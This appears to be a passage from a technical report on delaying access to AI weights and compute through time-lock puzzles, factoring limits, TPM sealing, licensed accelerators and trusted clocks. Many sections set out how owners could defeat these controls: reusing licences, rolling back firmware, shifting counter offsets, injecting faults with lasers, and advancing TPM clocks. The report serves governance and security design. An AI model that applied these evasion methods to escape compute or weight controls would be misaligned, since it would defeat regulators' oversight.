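Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the answer on 15 April 2019 using an ordinary desktop processor and free arithmetic software. The computation took three years and three months (Rivest, 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*). A second team, led by Simon Peffers, finished on 10 May after only two months. It used a new squaring method on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange for a particular task.

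Fabrot's computer averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, four times the speed Rivest had predicted for 2034. The FPGA averaged about 15 million. Both did all 80 trillion squarings, so neither bypassed the sequential calculation, but the estimate of *S* was too low. Rivest said in MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* that the resources needed for one squaring had fallen by much more than predicted.

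A 30-day delay requires a much shorter forecast, but machines would still differ in speed. A puzzle that takes the FPGA 30 days would need about 40 trillion squarings, which would take Fabrot's desktop more than 19 months, but the specification allows one day's variation. A designer could require everyone to use the same squaring hardware, but a company that designs its own accelerators could probably design a faster squaring chip, and the puzzle would not reveal its use.

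Rivest set a replacement puzzle in 2019 and spoke of a 50-year target. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* says only that solving the puzzle should take at least 15 years.

### How large the modulus has to be

Anyone who factors *n* learns *p* and *q* and can then use the shortcut. Factoring can be split across many machines, so it matters how quickly a developer with a great many accelerators could factor *n*. The public factoring records were broken twice in September 2026.

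| Number factored | Size | When | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2020 | 2,700 years of work for one processor core, spread over a few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 2026 | 4,900 GPU-days in about two weeks, worth some $414,000 |
| An RSA challenge number | 896 bits | September 2026 | Thousands of chips for about 10 days |

The 2020 figures come from *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260 with a known algorithm, using AI coding agents to help move the heavy computation onto GPUs. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that this made the longest stage about ten times cheaper. Anthropic's Steve Weis used Claude in the 896-bit factorisation, according to The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

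A 1,024-bit modulus is now too small. Breaking one is usually estimated to take about 2<sup>80</sup> operations, 64 times the 2<sup>74</sup> that Cook gives for RSA-260 in *New RSA number factored*. Multiplying Lu's cost and computing time by 64 gives about $26 million and 314,000 GPU-days, or a little over three days for a developer with 100,000 accelerators of the same speed. This estimate is crude, and one stage of the work doesn't divide neatly among so many chips, but the work could take several times longer and still finish within 30 days. It would also cost much less than training a leading model again.

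Issuing many puzzles of that size weakens the delay further, because an attacker can factor their keys in batches. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI agents at Google DeepMind found a batch method that cuts the work of factoring each additional 1,024-bit key about 30-fold compared with earlier methods.

Cook estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 10<sup>10</sup> times as much work as factoring RSA-260. On the same 100,000 accelerators, that comes to more than a million years, though Root.cz rightly warns against reading too much into this kind of scaling. The modulus size Rivest chose for LCS35 in 1999 has held up well. The puzzle's answer is about 600 digits long, according to WHDH, which implies a modulus of about 2,000 bits.

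A better algorithm would change these figures. On 25 November 2026 Google released a paper by its AI system Cogentic with a proposed proof that would improve a 1992 guarantee on factoring time. Google had not yet released the files that let others check the proof by computer. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that the method behind the factoring records already seemed to run about that fast in practice. If the proof is correct, it confirms a speed that was already expected, but it doesn't break any keys. A few days later a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, but no such result appeared.

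In *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, Jacobs describes a 2025 Google estimate that a quantum computer with just under a million imperfect quantum bits could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week. Existing machines have hundreds or thousands of quantum bits. The modulus only has to resist factoring for as long as the wait, so a designer setting a 30-day puzzle today can reasonably use 2,048 bits, or 3,072 for some margin. A larger modulus makes each squaring slower, so *S* has to be measured at the chosen size.

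Hardware locks use the same kinds of mathematics to check signatures, and they must stay secure for much longer than a single puzzle. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant *roots of trust*, the built-in keys and code against which a chip checks everything else. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* quotes the agency's warning that roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A joint government statement the same day said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. Still, anyone who learned to forge a chip's signature could pass attestation and collect the key from any of the services described above. Makers of a lock meant to last ten years should include a way to replace the signature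 algorithm.

### After the key is out

A delay settles when the key comes out. What happens to it afterwards depends on who receives it.

| Method | Who gets the key | What is then unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| TPM with a time condition, used alone | The software on that machine, and so its owner | Every copy of that version, on any machine, once the owner copies the key |
| Scheduled publication, used alone | Everyone | Every copy of the encrypted files, including stolen ones |
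| Time-lock puzzle, used alone | Whoever finishes the calculation, and anyone they tell | Every copy of the encrypted files that those people can reach |
| Any of these, with release only to an attested enclave | The enclave | The running model's outputs, and the weights if the enclave has a flaw or someone attacks the hardware |

Once a key has leaked, withholding it again doesn't protect the files it encrypted. The developer can encrypt the weights with a new key, but the old key still decrypts the old files, and somebody may have kept copies. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. Giving each version of a model its own data key at least keeps one leaked key from exposing the other versions.

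An enclave avoids most of this only if its program never writes the weights out. The program contains no secrets, so its makers can publish the source code and let anyone check it for an export function. They also need to show that the running program was built from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that gives the same result every time, so that a regulator can build the program independently and compare the two copies. The key service must also withhold the key from any enclave in debugging mode, which lets an operator watch the program run and read what it decrypts.

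*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the restriction into the accelerator. A secure processor would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the machine and encrypt any weights leaving the chip, so that only other specified chips could use them, under specified rules. A developer could then move a model between data centres without holding a usable key. The full design existed only on paper. A prototype then in progress used ordinary parts and cost under $5,000 a unit, but it was not intended to meet all of the design's security requirements.

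## Delaying computation by making chips need a licence

Withholding a decryption key delays access to one set of weights, but the developer can still use its machines to train another model. Delaying computation itself requires accelerators that will not run without a *licence*, a signed message that sets how much work the chip may do. Researchers call this *offline licensing* because a chip can check a signature without a network connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that a physical storage device could carry licences to a data centre with no internet connection.

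### A licence checked by firmware

Petrie's 2024 design would be a firmware update for chips that customers already own. Each licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles, one chip's identity number and the licence's own serial number. A regulator signs the file.

When the chip powers on, secure boot first checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so an owner who swapped in a different key would break the manufacturer's signature. The chip then follows these steps:

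1. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence. The identity number must match the chip's own, the serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance), and the regulator's signature must be valid.
2. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If a licence passes, the chip records its serial number as used and then adds the cycles to a meter.
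4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 GHz would use up in about 6.8 days. A developer running 100,000 chips continuously would need nearly 15,000 licences a day, so software would have to do most of the requesting and loading.

A chip loses its unused allowance when it loses power. A chip that crashes on its second day loses about five days of allowance and needs another licence. Saving the allowance would require permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite. O'Gara and colleagues suggest copying the remaining allowance to flash memory about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last save when the power fails. Saving it much more often would wear out the flash.

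### How an owner might cheat the firmware

The most obvious way to cheat is to use one licence many times. The chip's record of used serial numbers prevents this only if the owner can't alter the record. If the record is kept in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy it before loading a licence and restore the old copy afterwards. Signing the record wouldn't help, because the old copy has a valid signature too.

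Petrie's stronger defence uses eFuses, tiny internal links that the chip can burn but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If it has 100, burns one per licence and stays in service for five years, each licence has to last 18 days on average, even if the chip never restarts. With 30 spare fuses, each licence has to last 61 days. The regulator therefore gets better protection against reuse but has to issue larger allowances, which keep chips running longer after it decides to stop them.

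An owner could also load an older version of the firmware, from before licensing, which still has the manufacturer's genuine signature. The usual defence is a *ratchet*, a counter that can only go up and that records the oldest version the chip will accept. It works only if someone advances it, because an owner can load any flawed version that the ratchet still permits and exploit the flaw. Petrie therefore wants each chip's attestation to include the ratchet's value.

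The regulator could limit stockpiling by issuing more licences only after attestation that a chip has used its earlier ones. Chips could still hold some unused licences, because Petrie also wants them to store several so that approved customers don't face interruptions.

The meter is harder to protect. An attacker might interfere with its signal wires, or find a way to use the chip that avoids the check for zero. Comparing several meters would reveal some tampering, and the chip could then discard the rest of its allowance. Petrie accepts that firmware on existing hardware can't withstand a determined physical attack, but argues that such attacks may be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

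### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design, the chip that fails closed, has thousands of small locks called security blocks built into its circuits. Each block contains a random number generator, a circuit that checks signatures, a counter for the allowance and circuitry that does a small part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Without that work, the chip's results are useless.

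To renew the allowance, each block generates a random 128-bit nonce. A controller on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs each one and returns it. Each block checks the signature against its own nonce and, if the signature is valid, adds a fixed amount to its counter. The counter then drops by one for every operation the block performs. The controller and the network need no special protection, because neither can forge a signature.

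The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, so at four transistors per gate, each block needs a little under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, or about 0.5%. The public key is part of the wiring, so the chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract.

A licence depends only on the nonce, so an old licence would work again if any block generated the same nonce, but this is very unlikely. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block renewed its licence twice a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion nonces. The chance that a new nonce matched any of them would be about 10<sup>-25</sup>.

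The communication would be a bigger burden than the circuitry. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out roughly 10 kB, enough for about 600 nonces. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kB. For 100,000 such chips, the authoriser would have to produce a billion signatures per renewal, or about 11,600 a second if chips renewed daily. Operators of isolated data centres may also object to sending out any regular stream of random-looking data, because nobody can tell by inspection whether it hides something else.

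### Whether an attacker has to beat every block

An attacker usually needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to protect everything. Petrie argues that his blocks reverse this, because an attacker who disables one of them gains almost nothing. The attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. If a method has a 99% chance of working on each block, independently of the others, the chance that it works on all 10,000 is about 10<sup>-44</sup>.

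The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows at most $100,000 a chip, or $10 a block. But the limit per block matters only for attacks that have to be repeated on each block, and several attacks don't.

| Attack | Petrie's defence | Does the attacker have to repeat it for each block? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring circuits with a focused ion beam | Features too fine for most such tools; lock transistors placed beside working ones | Yes |
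| Causing errors with a laser | Many separate circuits; checks at random moments; sensors that clear the allowance | Yes |
| Causing errors with a dip in voltage | The same | Perhaps not, because blocks may share a power supply |
| Running work only on parts of the chip that no block controls | An audit of the layout | No; one usable path is enough |
| Breaking the signature algorithm | Several block designs with different algorithms | No, for all blocks of the same design |
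| A backdoor added at the design stage or in the factory | An audit of the design; taking apart a sample of finished chips | No |
| Stealing the authoriser's key | A quorum of keyholders; separate keys for different batches of chips | No; it unlocks the whole batch |

Having thousands of blocks therefore protects mainly against physical attack. It doesn't make the mathematics, the manufacturing or the key safer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the blocks are exposed all over the chip, with no single protective boundary. A sealed enclosure could provide that boundary, but it would also create a single target.

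### A block without cryptography

Petrie suggests giving each chip several kinds of block, including one that uses no cryptography, in case someone breaks the signature algorithm. A trusted facility programs 10,000 secret bits into this last block, and the authoriser keeps a copy. The block's nonce picks out 50 positions, and a valid licence is the list of bits at those positions.

Each licence reveals up to 50 bits to anyone who intercepts it. Petrie assumes monthly licences, about 100 over five years, so an eavesdropper learns at most 5,000 bits, half of the secret. To forge the next licence, the eavesdropper would still have to guess around 25 bits, which have 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) combinations. With a forced delay of one second per guess, trying them all would take 388 days.

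That figure holds only if the block keeps the same nonce while the attacker guesses. If it picks 50 new positions after every wrong answer, some nonces will mostly cover bits that the attacker already knows. The attacker knows any given bit half of the time and guesses it correctly half of the remaining time, so the chance of getting it right is three in four. The chance for all 50 is (3/4)<sup>50</sup>, about one in 1.8 million, so at one guess a second the attacker needs about 20 days on average. The attacker can also work on all the blocks in a chip at once.

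Keeping one nonce through a restart would require more permanent memory in the block. Enlarging the secret would be simpler. If it had 20,000 bits, the eavesdropper would know at most a quarter of them after five years, and the attack would take about 500 years instead of 20 days. The one-second pause also needs protection, because an owner who could speed up the clock that times it could guess faster.

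### Moving the clock to the authoriser

Both of Petrie's designs enforce an expiry, so the chip works until its allowance runs out and then stops. Neither design has a rule that delays a valid licence.

Chips face a minimum wait only if the authoriser refuses to sign licences for them until that wait is over. Suppose a developer must wait 30 days before using a new group of chips, all of which start with no allowance. The developer files its request on 1 March. The authoriser's server records the date, and the authoriser signs nothing for those chips until 31 March. The chips stay idle until then, however many nonces they send.

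The chips don't need a trusted clock, because the wait is timed by a clock in the authoriser's building, out of the owner's reach. Heating a chip's clock crystal, setting its clock forward or cutting its power has no effect on the wait. Designers of a minimum wait on computation can therefore leave out the trusted clock, which is the component furthest from being a finished product.

Every licence in the 2025 design is newer than the request for it, because nobody can sign a licence in advance for a nonce, a random number that doesn't exist yet. The 2024 licences have no nonce, so a chip that stored one in January can load it in June. To enforce a delay, the authoriser would have to make sure that the developer had no unused licences when the wait began. However, Petrie's 2024 paper offers a variant for chips without secure memory, in which the chip sends the regulator random data each time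 it boots. This prevents developers from stockpiling licences as well as reusing them.

The authoriser should attach the wait to the developer's request, not to particular nonces. A power cut on day 12 of a 30-day wait may wipe the nonces, and the chips will then generate new ones. If the wait is attached to the request, the authoriser can still sign the new nonces on day 30, so the power cut does not extend the developer's wait.

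*Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, divides the work in a similar way. A slow process away from the chip decides whether to sign a licence, and a fast one on the chip counts down the budget without needing a connection. But the licences also contain start and end dates, which a chip can't enforce without a trusted clock.

When the authoriser times the delay, it can sign a licence early, by mistake or under pressure, so how reliable the delay is depends on who holds the keys. The licence also covers any work the chip can do, so a developer with licensed chips already serving its customers can start the new project on those. Preventing this would require either halting the developer's whole business for 30 days or issuing licences for particular models or tasks, which Petrie leaves to future work.

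### How long chips keep running after a stop

An authoriser that decides to stop a group of chips has to wait for them to use up what they already hold. The longest they can run at full speed is:

(unspent allowance + allowance in stored licences) ÷ rate of use

The same stock carries approved customers through network failures, so shortening the lag also shortens the outage they can survive.

| Arrangement | Outage that a busy chip can always survive | Longest full-speed running after a stop |
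|---|---|---|
| One 6.8-day licence, replaced when it runs out | None | 6.8 days |
| The same, with one spare always in store | 6.8 days | 13.6 days |
| The same, with four spares | 27 days | 34 days |
| 2025 design, topped up every day to three days' work | 2 days | 3 days |

These figures count days of work, which needn't be consecutive, because an owner can slow the chips down or leave them idle and do the work months later. For a limit on training, the total amount of work matters more than when it is done. On 100,000 chips, 6.8 days of work is about 8% of a 90-day training run on the same chips, and 34 days is about 38%.

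The authorities can stop chips that use the 2025 design faster by cutting the power. Every block restarts with no allowance, so an inspector who switches off the building ends the lag at once. In the firmware design, switching off wipes only the current allowance, and the chips load their stored licences when they restart. The drawback of the 2025 design is that after an ordinary blackout, no chip can resume work until the authoriser has signed new nonces for all of them.

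The owner of a powered chip can still save its allowance by leaving it idle. The real-time clock that O'Gara and colleagues suggest would solve this by giving each licence an expiry date. The 2025 design might need only a simpler change, in which each block counts the ticks of its own oscillator instead of operations. The allowance would then run down even while the chip was idle, and it is already lost when the power goes off. The oscillator would have to keep a steady rate even if the owner changed the chip's temperature or voltage. The authoriser can also limit the lag by capping each chip's unused allowance at a fixed number of days' work, though it would have to assume that the chip hadn't used any of its earlier allowance.

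### A gate that approves one job at a time

The nearest working prototype is a gate that approves individual jobs, described in *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026). The gate ran on a small FPGA board with an accelerator that multiplies matrices. A second board acted as the authority and encrypted the complete instructions for each approved job together with a sequence number, using a key that the software on the first board didn't have.

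The gate is the processor's only route to the accelerator. It checks each job in full before letting any of it through, and rejects any job whose sequence number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. It marks the number as used before passing on the instructions, so a job that fails halfway can't run again.

El-Hadedy tested the gate with a small language model that needs 210 jobs for each run. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about 10 microseconds per job, or between 0.5% and 1.4% of the accelerator's running time. A computer-checked proof shows that, for every possible sequence of inputs, the gate releases nothing unless its cipher circuit has reported a valid job. The proof holds however that circuit behaves, so it doesn't establish that the circuit computes the cipher correctly. El-Hadedy used standard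 test values and experiments to show that.

Each approval in this system covers only one or two milliseconds of work. If the authority stopped issuing approvals, the accelerator would run out of approved work almost at once, unless the software had saved some approved jobs to submit later in order. A lag this short requires constant contact with the authority, and El-Hadedy didn't measure how long the authority takes to prepare and deliver a job.

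The prototype, which has one gate for one accelerator and depends on a secret key inside the chip, doesn't test Petrie's blocks. El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope. A reset erases the gate's key and its record of past jobs, so trusted software has to control resets and load a new key after each one. The gate would offer little protection against an owner who controls that software.

### Objections and readiness

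The security researcher Rohlf (2024) compares licensed chips to digital rights management, the locks that companies put on films and games. Rohlf was criticising earlier proposals from RAND and CNAS, but the argument applies directly to the firmware design. If every chip runs the same firmware, an attacker who finds one flaw could unlock all of them cheaply. Rohlf wants the cost of an attack to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Petrie's thousands of blocks are meant to achieve the same thing.

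Rohlf also doubts that a manufacturer could repair flaws in chips that an adversary holds. CNAS proposes a security module that stops a chip from working until its owner installs the latest firmware. That would force an honest or careless owner to update, but it wouldn't restore control of a chip whose module someone had already broken.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that switching a chip off completely also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They propose slowing the chip instead by restricting its memory system. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, increasing the delay of the chip's shared cache eightfold made text generation 80% slower but hardly affected how fast the model read prompts. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its capacity had roughly the opposite effect, slowing prompt reading but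 hardly affecting generation. They tested only running models, not training them, and built no hardware.

Slowing chips down is a weaker penalty for a developer with a large fleet. After an 80% cut in performance, 100,000 chips can still do as much as 20,000 at full speed. Ansari describes a much harsher RAND scheme, which reduces a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. The same fleet would still have the power of 1,000 chips.

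The political objection is that whoever signs the licences can shut down other people's computers. Ansari expects many states to refuse to give anyone that power. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, in which the NSA built a way for US agencies to listen to phone calls. Worries about privacy and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. A licence reveals much less than a phone call, but the signing service would be an attractive target for anyone wanting to disrupt a country's AI industry. An accidental fault could do similar damage, and Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate customers from using their chips.

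Both of Petrie's designs exist only on paper. In 2024 he estimated that a proof of concept for the firmware would take about three months and a sturdier version six. From Nvidia's description, the H100 appeared to have secure boot and protection against old firmware already, but the number of spare fuses was unknown. Intel On Demand, the feature licensing scheme mentioned earlier, shows that licensing chip features can work commercially, but not that the lock would hold against a developer with billions of dollars at stake. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates firmware licensing as easy to introduce but low in tamper resistance.

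Ansari's April 2026 review classes hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections for advanced AI systems, advises buyers to approach manufacturers while a chip's architecture can still be changed, because hardware security features take years to develop. CNAS estimates that developing secure enough hardware would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari adds four more years for it to reach enough of the world's chips. If chipmakers started in December 2026, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

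## Measuring the wait with a powered clock

An authoriser that signs licences can time the wait with a clock in its own building. But a lock that releases a decryption key at the developer's site needs either a trustworthy clock there or trustworthy time from outside. The machines' owner may be able to change a clock's speed, set it forward or cut its power. Common types of clock differ in which of these they resist.

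### Oscillators and cycle counters

Every accelerator contains an oscillator, which pulses at a steady rate, and a counter that goes up by one with each pulse. Software divides the count by the pulse rate to get seconds. The count starts from zero whenever the chip powers on, so it can't measure a wait that includes a power cut.

Someone with administrator rights can falsify the time without opening the machine, as Nasrullah and Anwar explain in their survey of weaknesses in digital clocks. Processors change speed to save energy, and an administrator can change the speed without updating the clock software, which then converts pulses to seconds at the wrong rate. Newer Intel and Arm processors have a counter that keeps a fixed rate at any processor speed. But to support virtual machines, these processors can add an offset to the count before software reads it, and privileged software can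 change the offset. If the counter runs at a billion pulses a second, an offset of 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> makes 30 days appear to pass at once.

An attacker standing beside the machine can also shine a laser on the quartz crystal that sets the pulse rate. The heat changes the rate and leaves no digital trace. Lowering the processor's voltage just as it updates the clock can corrupt the new reading.

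A counter inside the gate, which no other software can reach, is still a good stopwatch for intervals of a few seconds.

### Battery-backed real-time clocks

A *real-time clock* is a small circuit with its own crystal and usually its own battery, so it keeps running while the computer is off. The crystal typically vibrates 32,768 times a second, and the circuit halves that rate 15 times to get one pulse a second.

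Even a clock with an inexpensive crystal is accurate enough. Nasrullah and Anwar write that systems with such crystals may drift by several minutes a day when cut off from network time, far more than the 20 ppm tolerance that NXP gives. But five minutes a day is an error of only 0.35%, well within the 1.6% that the 30-day specification allows.

The operating system can set an ordinary real-time clock to any date, so it could end the wait early. But the lock doesn't need the date to enforce a minimum wait, because it only subtracts the clock's reading at the time of the request from the current reading. A manufacturer could therefore leave out the command that sets the clock.

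The owner could still remove the crystal and feed in faster pulses. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo proposing AI chips that enforce agreed rules, therefore protects the real-time clock with sensors that detect tampering. A cheap extra check is to compare the crystal with a simple oscillator inside the chip.

If that oscillator is accurate to 1.2%, the gate can reject a crystal that appears more than 1.2% fast. But the oscillator may itself be running 1.2% fast, so a crystal that is 2.4% fast could pass. With that crystal, a count of 30 days and 12 hours would end about five hours short of 30 days. Setting the gate to 30 days and 18 hours keeps the wait above 30 days and still meets the 31-day limit.

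### The TPM's clock

The tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_readclock(1)* describes two running times that a TPM keeps: *time* is how long the TPM has been on, and *clock* is the total time it has been on since it was last cleared. Neither advances without power, so if a server is off for ten days of a 30-day wait, *clock* advances by only 20 days.

Before a normal shutdown, the computer signals the TPM, which saves the exact clock reading. After a sudden power cut, the clock restarts from its last scheduled save. The TPM then marks the clock as not *safe*, because it may repeat readings it has already given. This marking can last until the next scheduled save. TCG allows long gaps between saves because frequent writes can wear out the memory.

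With up to 70 minutes between saves, ten sudden power cuts would add less than 12 hours to a minimum wait, not counting the time the machine was off. A rule that makes a permission expire should also require a safe clock.

The TPM2_ClockSet command moves the TPM's clock forward, provided the new reading is higher than the current one and below a ceiling that the clock would never reach in normal use. The command accepts either owner authorisation or platform authorisation, which normally belongs to the machine's firmware. In the earlier sealed-key example, an owner can simply set the clock to 7,635,200,000, the reading at which the TPM releases the key.

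TCG included this command because the clock falls behind whenever the machine is off, and it expects operators to make one large correction after each start. Operators therefore need the authority to move the clock forward, which a dishonest operator could use to skip the wait. An authoriser could hold the owner's password instead, but a developer who controlled the firmware might still get platform authorisation.

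Either authorisation also lets the owner change the clock's speed. A TPM's clock may run up to 15% fast before any adjustment, and the owner may be able to add another 15%. Together these could make the clock about 32% fast, so a count of 30 days and 12 hours would end after about 23 days.

Testing *time* instead of *clock* would prevent the sudden jump, because TPM2_ClockSet changes only *clock*. The authoriser would seal the key until *time* reached its present reading plus the wait. But the owner can speed up *time* too, so the authoriser would have to set a wait of nearly 40 days to guarantee 30. If the owner didn't speed it up, the wait would exceed the 31-day limit by more than a week. *Time* also goes back to zero when its circuit loses power.

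The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025) keeps the rules on forward setting, authorisation and speed. The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the current edition, and a designer should confirm the rules in that edition before relying on them.

### Counters and fuses record events

A TPM can also hold *monotonic counters*, which only go up. If someone deletes a counter and creates another with the same name, the new one starts above any value the old one reached. Some counters save their value only occasionally, and after a sudden power cut the TPM raises them to the highest value they could have reached. In an example from TCG, a counter with a saved value of 95,137 resumes at 98,303. The eFuses in Petrie's licensing design are a physical version of a monotonic counter.

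Counters and fuses don't measure time, because something else has to trigger each count or blow each fuse. If a lock opened after 30 counts, an owner able to trigger them could open it in a second. A trustworthy clock could trigger one count a day instead, but the lock would then depend on that clock. Fuses would also run out. At one fuse a day, a chip with 100 to spare could record only three 30-day waits.

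A counter can protect a lock's records from being replaced with an older copy. Suppose an authoriser cancels a request on day 20. The owner could restore a copy of the records from day 19, in which the request is still valid, and wait out the remaining days. To prevent this, the gate raises a counter whenever it changes the records and stores the new value with them. The restored copy contains a lower value than the counter, so the gate rejects it.

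### Apple's passcode delays

The iPhone already enforces a minimum wait on whoever is holding it. According to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*, the fourth wrong guess at the passcode brings a one-minute delay, and the next five bring delays of 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 3 hours and 8 hours. The tenth wrong guess disables the phone until someone connects it to a computer. The Secure Enclave, a security processor separate from the main one, enforces the delays.

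Without the delays, someone could try all one million six-digit passcodes in about 22 hours, because each guess takes about 80 milliseconds and has to run on the phone itself. With them, nine wrong guesses trigger delays totaling 12 hours and 21 minutes, and only one more guess is allowed. A thief therefore has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a randomly chosen passcode.

If someone restarts the phone during a delay, the delay starts over. The phone therefore has to store the number of failed guesses, but not how long it was off, so it can enforce the wait without a clock that keeps running when the power is cut.

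The 30-day specification also restarts the wait when its clock fails, but a developer whose clock fails on day 29 loses 29 days, while an iPhone's owner loses at most eight hours. The iPhone's delays depend on Apple's control of the Secure Enclave's software. A developer that could install its own software on the security chip could remove the wait.

### Time inside protected programs

Moving a lock into an enclave hides its memory from the operating system but doesn't give it a trustworthy clock. Programs in Intel's SGX enclaves could request the time with sgx_get_trusted_time. Nasrullah and Anwar explain that the operating system delivered the answer and could delay it, making the enclave mistake an old time for the current one. Later versions of SGX let an enclave read the processor's fixed-rate counter directly, but a hostile operating system can shift the counter's reading by changing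 its offset.

Researchers proposed two repairs. Timeseal protects Intel's trusted-time function against delays, while T3E relies on a TPM, so it again depends on who can set the TPM's clock. Neither includes a secure way to synchronise with outside time. Intel has since removed the trusted-time function from its SGX software for Linux, the usual operating system for servers.

Arm's TrustZone, another protected environment, gives its software direct access to a secure counter and timer, so an owner would need to find a flaw in that software. Nasrullah and Anwar count 50 known vulnerabilities in one such program, OP-TEE, between 2018 and 2023, seven of them critical. The Linux kernel had 1,198 in the same period, 549 of them critical, so the smaller program looks safer for a clock.

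Their own proposal is a fixed-rate counter that software cannot change, with a separate processor to synchronise it. They suggest building on the Time Card, an open hardware design that does the synchronising but was not designed to resist attackers.

### Signed time from outside

Most computers correct their clocks over the internet using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). An extension called Network Time Security uses cryptography to check that each message came from the right server and that nobody altered it.

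Delayed messages can make a clock that is set over the internet inaccurate. Nasrullah and Anwar cite a proof that synchronisation is safe from delays only if messages take the shortest path, which the internet doesn't guarantee. Asking several servers over different routes helps, unless the attacker controls a device that carries all the traffic, as the owner of a data centre does. GPS time is no safer, because the owner can unplug the antenna and connect a cheap generator of false signals.

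Late messages do little harm to a minimum wait, because holding a message back only keeps the gate shut for longer. A signed message dated 31 March still proves that 31 March has arrived.

The start of the wait needs more care, because a developer could save a message that carried only a date and present it after training had finished, which would shorten the real wait. The server should therefore sign the date together with the hash of the encrypted weights, as the agents in Rivest's 1996 scheme could. Drand's published signatures could mark the end of a wait because they prove that a date has arrived, but they can't mark the start because they don't prove when a file came into existence.

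An owner could prolong an expiring permission by holding messages back. To prevent this, the gate has to send a nonce with each request and time the reply on its own counter. If the reply is dated 12:00:00 and arrives four seconds after the request, the true time is between 12:00:00 and 12:00:04. The gate should assume the later time, and end the permission if no reply comes.

Servers can also send false times. The survey describes work by Kwon and colleagues, who used a handful of malicious servers in the public NTP pool to disrupt clients across entire countries. A lock should accept time only from named servers whose keys it already holds, and should require several of them to agree on the time.

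### Batteries and radioisotope cells

A local clock and its tamper sensors need power when the machine is unplugged. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* suggests batteries and a power supply during shipping. It also suggests a fail-safe in which electricity holds back a small destructive charge, so that a loss of power destroys the chip. With this fail-safe, if one battery in a thousand failed each year, a developer with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them annually without having done anything wrong.

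The tamper sensors usually need a larger battery than the clock does. A 225 milliamp-hour coin cell could in theory run a clock that draws half a microamp for 51 years, though the cell would decay well before then. If the sensors drew 20 microamps, the same cell would last about 15 months.

A radioisotope cell, or *betavoltaic*, works like a solar cell but is powered by electrons from radioactive decay instead of light. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, and nickel-63 has one of about 100 years. After ten years, a tritium cell would still have about 57% of its original output and a nickel-63 cell about 93%, ignoring wear in the semiconductor. The owner can't drain either cell early by making the circuit draw more power.

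A tritium cell's drawback is its very low power. One curie of tritium releases about 34 microwatts, and a cell that is 6% efficient turns about two of those into electricity. That is enough for the clock in this example, which uses 1.5 microwatts at three volts. The sensors would use 60 microwatts and need about 30 curies. Small tritium cells are on sale, but a large fleet would contain a lot of regulated radioactive material. A replaceable battery makes more sense in a data centre, where the clock is rarely without mains power. A radioisotope cell would suit a chip whose protections had to keep working through years in storage.

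### A clock for the 30-day lock

The specification asks for a clock that counts while the machine is off, that nobody can set, and that stays within 1.6%.

| Clock | Counts while the machine is off? | Can the owner move it forward? | Within 1.6%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor's fixed-rate counter | No | Yes, with the offset | Normally |
| Ordinary real-time clock | Yes, on its battery | Yes | Yes |
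| TPM clock | No | Yes, with owner authorisation | Not guaranteed |
| Sealed real-time clock with no setting command | Yes, on its battery | Only by tampering | Yes |
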